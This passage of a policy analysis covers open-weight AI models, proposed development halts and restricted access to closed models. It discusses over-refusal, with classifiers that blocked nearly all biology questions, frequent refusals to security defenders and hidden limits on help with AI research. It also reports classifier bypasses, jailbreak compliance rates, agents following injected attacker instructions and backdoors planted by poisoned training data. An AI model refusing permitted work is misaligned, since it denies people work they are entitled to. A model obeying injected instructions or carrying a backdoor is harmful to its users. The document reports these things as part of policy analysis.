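Whether the firm could keep fine-tuning K3 depends on whose operations the law counts. If it counted everything that went into the model, the firm would have to stop even a very small adjustment, because Moonshot's operations would already put K3 over the limit. That rule would mostly hurt American users of open models, who pose little risk of building superintelligence when they fine-tune K3 on a subject such as contract law. If the law counted only what the firm added, the firm could carry on, since ordinary fine-tuning uses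 nowhere near 16 trillion tokens, but a well-funded company could also improve an open model a great deal. MIRI's separate, lower limit for further training is better than either rule.

Moonshot could keep working under either version. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence in other countries, but until such an agreement existed, the pause would apply only in the United States. Enforcement there would also be uneven, because a firm with customers and employees would probably obey, while an individual fine-tuning K3 on a rented server abroad would be hard to detect.

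### The pacing letter and Amodei's first essay

AI company staff and executives have made looser proposals. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development* describes "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that appeared in July 2026, as a petition by workers at major labs for a mechanism to slow development. Neither that account nor the Institute for Progress's mentions a position on open weights. The signatories want international coordination, which could include open developers in China, but it would be a stretch to say the letter calls for including them.

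Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* does not contain the words "open weights", according to Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad*. Amodei proposes that models which reach a certain level of capability should need certificates about their alignment, that outside evaluators should work inside the labs, and that American labs should get an antitrust exemption so they can coordinate on safety. He also wants tighter controls on chips for China and a ban on unauthorised distillation.

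Xataka argues that nearly all of this is easy for a closed lab and impossible for an open one. A certificate for a closed model still describes the model people use three months later, but users of an open model may have removed the safeguards the certificate covered.

Open-weight developers may be unable to meet a requirement for alignment certificates, but they could meet the other requirements. Evaluators could work inside Mistral or Moonshot, as they could at Anthropic, and watch how the company trains its models and uses them internally. Open developers could also measure a model's capabilities before release, and models below the threshold wouldn't need a certificate. The main conflict would be over the strongest open models, where a regulator would have to decide whether to accept a promise that the developer can't keep once the weights are released.

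The article also points to a commercial motive. GPT-5.5 costs about 150 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Flash for the same amount of output, so Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if cheap open rivals disappeared. Xataka expects the rules to hold back mainly American and European open developers, since Qwen and DeepSeek models are already on computers all over the world. An antitrust exemption would add to the imbalance by letting the American frontier labs set limits together without Mistral. These concerns give Congress a reason not to leave the drafting to the companies, but they don't show that the limits would be wrong.

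In discussing open weights elsewhere, Anthropic again favours controls on chips and distillation. Many of the Chinese companies that distil American models release their own models' weights, but Anthropic treats this as much less relevant than the distillation.

Companies' private positions may differ from their public ones. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI have lobbied to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI also signed a public letter against regulating open weights.

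### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on 30 November

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic is also training its sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal. A thief could turn a closed model into an open one by publishing its weights.

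The delay applies only to Anthropic. Amodei wants a federal law for everyone else, and the Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, lists his five principles for it. Companies would assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government bodies or licensed auditors would test models and could block the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would restrain AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. It would also limit the pace of the most capable models, either by capping the compute companies use to make AI more capable or, as Amodei prefers, by forbidding them to train and deploy models at a given level without matching safeguards.

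The power to block a release could affect open developers more than any other part of the proposal, if the law covers them at all. Amodei would apply the law only to companies whose models are the most capable or close to it, and he would let a regulator define the threshold. UA.News points out that this definition will determine whether start-ups and open-source developers have to comply.

A threshold that moves with the frontier might never cover open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points below the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index in November, and a regulator could reasonably decide that this isn't close. A fixed capability threshold would cover the closed labs first and open developers some months later. As costs fell, it would also cover much smaller groups, which could not afford auditors or a team of resident evaluators. A fixed threshold makes more sense for preventing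 misuse, because it depends on what a model can do.

Amodei's waiting periods work poorly for open models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that when Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The law he proposes would start with a longer wait, about 60 to 90 days, for any model significantly more capable than earlier ones. A closed lab can comply by keeping its own staff from using the model, but an open developer would also have to withhold the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could use them for research immediately.

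OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded with an essay a few hours later. They propose a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise in steps as safety methods improved. To move up a step, a company would have to show that it had safeguards for the risks at that level, beginning with people's ability to see and understand what the model is doing. The accounts of the essay in Business Standard and UA.News mention no rule for open weights. The essay does not specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

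For an open model, the first of those safeguards would lapse on release. The measure OpenAI suggests, perplexity, would work better. It reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text. Outsiders with the weights can calculate it themselves, while for a closed model they often have to rely on the company's figure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. A developer could also make its model look better by training it on the test texts.

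### Whether a halt needs a ban on open weights

People who want a halt disagree about whether it must also ban open weights. Some argued on LessWrong in November 2026 that it needn't. A halt is meant to prevent AI from improving itself until nobody can control it, which would take both a model good enough to do AI research and enough chips to test its ideas and train its successors. Open models are behind closed ones in research ability, and nearly all of their users lack the chips.

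The argument about chips is the stronger of the two. Sixteen H100s would need about 17 years to do the computation that a data centre with 100,000 H100s does in a day. The argument about ability holds only until open developers outside the halt reach the level where the frontier stopped. The later the halt begins, the more likely that level is to be good enough for AI research.

Scott Alexander has a different reason for being relaxed about open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he notes that closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. If the closed models are safe and an open one turns out not to be, that lead will leave time to warn people and prepare, and he thinks defenders will have the advantage after that as well. But if closed models stopped improving, open models would catch up, so someone who wants to halt frontier development can't also count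 on that lead for protection.

The argument for worrying about small users is that training a capable model takes less and less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, which 16 H100s could perform in about two years. After another four years it would take 10²², which the same chips could perform in about a week. Eventually, ordinary computers could train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

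Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about as much compute as two average years of progress. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a discovery that makes much better use of fine-tuning, or of the computing a model does while answering, because it might come with little warning. Open weights would make such a discovery more dangerous, because a small group could download a strong model and apply the new method at once instead of having to train one first.

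Even so, they propose banning the research and limiting further training, but not banning the publication of weights. If the research ban worked, the compute needed for a given capability would stop falling, and old open models would stay roughly as dangerous as they are now. A partly effective ban would still slow the decline. If the compute needed fell by a third each year instead of two-thirds, the drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations would take more than eleven years. A halt that let the research continue would be much weaker, and its supporters would have more reason to want open weights restricted.

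The effect of a ban on open weights also depends on which countries join the halt. If the halt bound China and everyone else, the limits on training would already prevent new open models above the ceiling, and a separate ban would add little. If only the United States halted, an American ban on open weights wouldn't stop the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing. Scher and colleagues expect that a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months under such a halt.

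Those who say a halt needs no general ban on open weights seem to be right about superintelligence, at least for some years, provided that the halt is international and covers further training. The exception is any strong closed model that a company already has when the halt begins and could later release. A short clause forbidding the publication of such models would close that gap, but none of the proposals here is known to contain one. Misuse is a separate matter, because hackers can do harm with models that can't improve themselves.

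### How the proposals compare

The answers for the bill come from its sponsors' summary. "None reported" means that published accounts of a proposal mention no position on the question.

| Proposal | Models already published | Further training of them | New open releases | Running them on private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Stay in use | Free below 10²² operations, with approval up to 10²³, banned above that | No rule on publishing, but limits on training cap how strong new models can be | Free on up to 16 H100s; larger clusters only under monitoring |
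| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not addressed, unless a model counts as superintelligence | Not addressed | Not addressed by name; the pause would stop advanced development in the United States | Not addressed, unless a model counts as superintelligence |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Amodei's September essay | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed by name; the strongest models would need certificates | Not addressed |
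| Amodei's November proposals | None reported | None reported | A regulator could block a dangerous release, if the law covers the developer | None reported |
| OpenAI's November proposals | None reported | None reported | None reported for open weights; safeguards required at each new level | None reported |

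## Restricted access to closed models and the open models outside it

Restricted access is already in use, while legislators have yet to act on proposals for a slowdown. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited who could use their most capable models, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the US government asked or ordered them to. Both companies kept developing new models, and open-weight models, which the restrictions did not cover, kept improving too.

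### How companies restrict a closed model

The simplest method is to release a model in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build and maintain widely used software, so they could search their own code for flaws. The programme, called Project Glasswing, added about 150 organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The public had no access at first. On 22 May Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

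Eighteen days later, Anthropic released a model in two versions with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before the launch.

Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers as they pass through Anthropic's servers. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so a trick that gets slightly past the classifier usually unlocks only those. A more serious trick might unlock one dangerous ability, and the worst would unlock a whole class of them.

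Fable 5.1's classifiers probably also lower its performance for legitimate users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. The two are the same model, so most of the difference probably comes from tasks that the classifiers handed to Opus 4.8.

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security staff, depends more on who the user is. Approved defenders can join the Daybreak Blue tier, which offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*. In August the company also gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI may require identity checks for security firms that use its models on behalf of clients.

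OpenAI combined several of these methods for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this level as the ability, with the right tools, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra widely but limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Daybreak Blue users will get access to these functions next. When testers tried to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one attempt in twelve still succeeded.

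Some of these methods have a rough equivalent for open models, but only up to the day of publication.

| Method | Example from 2026 | What a developer of open models could do |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations and later 150 more | Give defenders early copies, then publish |
| Identity checks | Daybreak | Check early users only |
| Separate versions | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Publish a weaker version, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, and keep the stronger one |
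| Classifiers | Fable 5 | Run them on its own service, but not on private copies |
| Government tests before release | GPT-5.6 | Submit the model before publishing it |

### The government's part in June and July

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability. The head of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for publishing or releasing models.

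The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, warns that the scheme could miss dangers if companies decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. The threshold also depends only on a model's hacking ability, so a model could be very good at helping someone grow a virus and still not be covered.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the ban as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

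The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Kimi K2.7, an open model from Moonshot, could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could also write the exploit code.

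If Anthropic is right about this, the suspension denied attackers nothing they couldn't get from a free download. But it took Mythos 5 away from defenders, and the government did not restore access for a set of American organisations until 26 June. Anthropic has an interest in playing the incident down, and officials may have feared that a small bypass so soon after the launch meant larger ones would follow. But Anthropic reports that the government's own testers at CAISI tried both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

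The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same problem. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The release was to start with 20 partners. In a memo reported by Quartz (2026), Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer and that OpenAI didn't want this to become the long-term arrangement. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request.

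Officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the government approves model releases. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", and that companies alone decide when to release a model. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Even if testing is voluntary, a company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's product will probably not feel free to refuse it.

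### Whether open models escape the testing

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework required by the June order. It did not publish the framework or the tests, and it gave no starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with a meeting between officials and AI companies on 4 August.

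Several news organisations reported from that meeting that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the testing. American open models are exempt too, so Washington did not single out Chinese companies for favourable treatment. The reports agree, though The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* emphasises the Chinese models. Two sources in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* describe an exemption for open-weight models generally, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report the same in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

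According to American press reports relayed by the state news agency Xinhua, the framework applies to closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability. Companies and officials may interpret that phrase differently. Open models might also have to undergo testing later if their abilities increase sharply.

The exemption makes little difference for Chinese models. Moonshot would have no obligation to submit a model to a voluntary American scheme, and CAISI can test it once the weights are public, as it did with Kimi K3. Exempting American open models is harder to defend. Developers can't withdraw them after publication, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed models of the same ability. The exemption adds little risk while open models remain well below the hacking ability that worries the government, but the risk grows as they approach it.

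Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wants to support American open-source AI. He also argued that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. Dario Amodei has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Some officials have considered restricting open models directly.

Five Democratic senators want Congress to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. In a letter to Trump, they warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" that make Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable. A business choosing a model in late June had some reason to agree, because the best American model had just become unavailable overnight and Kimi K2.7 could not be withdrawn in the same way.

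### What defenders did with the extra months

Restricting a closed model gives chosen defenders a head start before open models catch up, which is how Anthropic presented Glasswing. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to less careful developers. Mythos Preview reached its first partners in April, so if open models are about eight months behind in hacking, the head start is ending now.

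Classifiers may make the head start slightly longer. A follower that distils Fable 5 gets many answers about hacking from Opus 4.8 instead, so it learns less about the most dangerous skills. But Fable 5 still answers ordinary programming questions, and much of that programming skill carries over to hacking.

By 22 May, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

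Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The number of serious flaws fell at each step towards repair.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Human reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
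| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

(Anthropic sent some reports straight to maintainers who asked for them, so the 530 include flaws that no reviewer had checked.)

Anthropic expected the scan to yield almost 3,900 serious flaws in all, based on the share that reviewers confirmed. The 75 repairs are about 2% of that. Anthropic says the number is low because the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public had hardly begun, some projects repair flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Several maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

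Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company expects people to trust its numbers without details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview are evidence against this claim, but Anthropic's own figures support his complaint about patches, at least for open-source projects.

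By late June, reviewers using OpenAI's tools had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, according to TestingCatalog, and the tools had automatically detected over 500,000 more fixes. These numbers look much better than the Glasswing figures, but it's hard to compare them without knowing how serious those flaws were.

Defenders did some of this work without a restricted model. In three weeks, companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, which anyone can buy. They were faster than the volunteer maintainers mainly because they were fixing their own code. Funding a few more paid maintainers might help the volunteers as much as extending secrecy by a few months.

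The 90-day period also limits how much a head start can achieve. If open models are four to seven months behind, only flaws found in the first one to four months get the full 90 days before attackers have an equally good model, and users then still have to install the fixes. The two-week delay to GPT-5.6 could have helped the government understand the model, but it was too short for much patching.

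Evidence up to May shows that defenders used the time well to find flaws, and that large companies also fixed many of them. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a newer count of open-source repairs, so whether the volunteer projects have caught up since then is unknown.

### Classifiers that protect only hosted models

In February 2026, the critic who had faulted *AI 2027* for leaving out open models made the same complaint about Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In it, Amodei describes the dangers he expects from powerful AI and how to defend against them. The critic admires much of the essay but says it never mentions open models in nearly 20,000 words.

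To prevent misuse, Amodei relies on training Claude to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that catch what the training misses, and keeping bad actors away from powerful models. The critic argues that all three assume a company controls the weights, so none of them works for a model that anyone can download.

The critic fears that if safeguards on the model can't work, the remaining defence might be for governments to watch everyone who could misuse it. Amodei warns against AI surveillance, even by democracies, and the critic doesn't want it either. But the critic argues that a plan for surviving powerful AI should at least admit the problem.

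Amodei doesn't appear to have answered the criticism directly, but he and Anthropic took relevant steps later in the year. Glasswing addressed the threat from models that Anthropic would not control, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses. In June Amodei signed the letter asking Congress to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which also work against users of any model. By August he was asking for government reviews of open models. The criticism therefore applies less to his position at the end of 2026 than to the essay.

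The critic is still right that classifiers can't protect against open models, and Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise. Classifiers can let a company sell its best model before an open equivalent exists without giving every customer the model's most dangerous abilities. That protection runs out as open models improve. Anthropic is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that takes this into account by scoring a bypass partly on how much it lets someone do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. A given bypass of Fable would therefore be rated less serious as open models become more capable.

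That is sensible for a single bypass, since there is little point in guarding what anyone can download. Over several years, though, it could let open developers decide which abilities closed companies protect. When OpenAI's researchers assessed gpt-oss, they saw a similar risk that small steps would add up.

### Legitimate users who turn to open models

Biologists and security staff have the opposite complaint, that the safeguards on closed models get in the way of their work. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic blocked almost all questions about biology, including many from people trying to understand their own test results. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), researchers still couldn't use Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development,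 and questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

The company's reason is that useful and harmful work in biology can look identical. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

Defenders also reported frequent refusals across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). AI researchers complained because Fable 5 originally limited its help with developing frontier language models without telling them. Anthropic estimated this affected about 0.03% of traffic, but later apologised and made the limits visible, as Fortune (2026) reports.

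An open model is an obvious alternative for people in these groups. In SecureBio's tests, open models refused much less than the best closed one, so a biologist with a harmless question would probably be refused less often. The clearest documented case of someone leaving a closed model for this reason is Hugging Face, which switched to an open model during its investigation of the July break-in.

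It is hard to tell how often people move to an open model because a closed one refused, as there seem to be no published figures. Chinese models have been downloaded billions of times, but they are also much cheaper and companies can adapt them, so the downloads don't show how many people switched because of refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI could check whether customers whose requests are often blocked later cancel, but neither appears to have released such a count.

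Fallback models probably keep many people from switching to open models. A biologist whose request Fable 5 refuses can still get an answer from Opus 5, so switching to Kimi only makes sense if Kimi does the job better or Opus refuses too. But Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Anthropic reports 52.3% for Opus 5. The companies may have run the test differently, but Opus 5 is no longer clearly the better choice, at least for programming.

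A biologist who switches to an open model doesn't become more dangerous by doing so. Switching harms research if the open model is worse, and it harms defence if security staff end up with the same tools as attackers. A laboratory or security firm that depends on open models also has a reason to oppose any limit on them.

Anthropic has tried to give customers fewer reasons to leave. With Fable 5.1, released in September, it lowered the price of typical work by about 25%. Customers will also be able to keep their data in cloud storage they control, once that system is ready. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software flaws, which its predecessor often refused to do, but not to write code that exploits them. Claude Code users should see about 60% fewer interruptions from its safeguards against hacking. Security staff and life scientists whose work is still blocked can apply through the company's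 verification programmes for versions that refuse less.

Verification works better for people with a recognised employer and time to fill in an application, such as a hospital's security team, than for a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project at night. Access also depends on nationality. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the US government over foreign partners. A bank in Brazil that wanted to search its own software for flaws could use Fable 5.1, with its remaining limits, or download an open model without those limits.

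## Restricting or attaching conditions to open releases

Keeping the best closed models from the public doesn't affect models that anyone can download, so some officials and researchers want rules for open releases too. Their proposals range from an outright ban to checks on people who rent powerful servers. A rule's strictness often matters less than who could enforce it, because most of the strongest open models come from China.

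### A ban above a capability or compute threshold

The strictest option is to ban publishing the weights of any model above a certain level, as *AI 2040* would. Interconnects, whose author opposes any ban, predicted that the most likely American version would block or indefinitely delay open models clearly stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. A California company might then be unable to publish a model as good as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger than GLM-5.2 and which the company's customers could already download.

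A threshold based on capability requires someone to test each model before release, and the result can go out of date when other people train the published model further. A threshold based on compute is simpler, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese model with the most training compute released by 20 October was estimated to have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A ban at 10²⁶, a common legal threshold, would therefore have missed every Chinese model released by then, including Kimi K3. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 2 ×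 10²⁵ in about 18 months.

Supporters of open models often object to much milder laws. In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and give the government an emergency shutdown power. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending, but critics still feared that a regulator could lower the thresholds until they covered open developers. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi replies that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophic misuse. That is right about laws that control models. Governments can also reduce the harm in other ways, such as screening DNA orders, but these measures won't be ready for some time.

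The United States came closest to controlling model weights by law in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued an export rule called the AI Diffusion framework. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the rule did not cover open-weight models or closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, criticises the exclusion for leaving most open development outside the controls.

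The exclusion had a legal reason as well as a political one. American export law generally does not restrict published information, and in the encryption disputes of the 1990s some courts treated computer code as protected speech. Nobody knows whether courts would treat model weights, which are large files of numbers, the same way, but a ban on publishing them would certainly be challenged in court.

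The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. That August, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios recalled that Washington had been debating a ban on open-weight models a year earlier and suggested that the administration opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

### A ban on Chinese models

A year later the administration was itself considering restrictions. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which within a day replaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for website coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). No Chinese model had led that ranking before. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that officials considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling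 American models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual-property theft. Supporters of open models feared that this reasoning could also restrict models whose developers had copied nothing.

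Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build K3 and of illegally obtaining advanced Nvidia chips. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot unveiled K3, because the government had forced Anthropic to switch it off for most of June. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in K3's training, but it could hardly have built the whole model from them in that time.

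The US government could forbid American companies to use Chinese models, or it could impose sanctions on the developers, which would probably stop American cloud companies from hosting the models. Either measure would restrain law-abiding businesses but not a criminal with a private copy. Dario Amodei, setting out Anthropic's position, likewise writes that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

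Enforcement would also require a definition of "Chinese". Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks what would happen to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a version of it hosted in Europe. Developers have published 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, and some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A ban that covered all derived models would affect much American software, but developers could easily avoid a ban on only the originals by training the models a little further.

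Restrictions would mainly hurt small companies and researchers. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter on 22 July citing a survey in which nearly half the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

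There is a better argument for keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek were also about 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow an attacker's instructions hidden in their task. In tests by the security firm CrowdStrike, mentioning subjects such as Tibet made DeepSeek's R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws. Anthropic and AISI found that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can create a backdoor, though there is no public evidence that China's government has planted one.

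These findings matter to a water company that wants an AI agent to manage its pumps. They have little to do with deliberate misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals from an American model too. OpenAI's open gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the CAISI study, so the weakness comes from how DeepSeek trained its models, not from open weights. A purchasing rule for government and critical infrastructure would deal with most of the danger and impose a fraction of the burden of a general ban.

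### China's own controls

Only the Chinese government can order Moonshot, Zhipu or Alibaba not to publish. In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models (CNAS, 2026). The options went as far as barring public release. Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping urged attendees at a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, from Transpacifica, notes that the government already had the legal power to limit open releases and had not used it, which suggested it wasn't very worried about them.

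On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that passed any one of three thresholds. The core technology includes the weights, unfinished versions of the model and methods for training it efficiently.

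| Threshold in the draft | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in training | None known | Most have too few chips to reach it anyway |
| 2 trillion parameters | Four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 | Publish a slightly smaller model |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | Difficult, since a high place on a single measure might be enough |

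The draft excludes weights that are already public. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that it also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. US policy is nearly the reverse. In June the US Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export that needed a licence, while the rule it had dropped in 2025 had exempted published weights. China's approach is more logical for preventing misuse, because a company can cut off a hosted user but can't take back weights that someone has downloaded.

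China's draft revision of its technology export catalogue may have little effect on open models. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), notes that the Commerce Ministry plans automatic licences for open-source releases. If the licences are automatic, officials would learn who is publishing what, but the scheme would block very little. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could shut off the supply, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. Both readings are plausible because the government could later stop issuing licences automatically.

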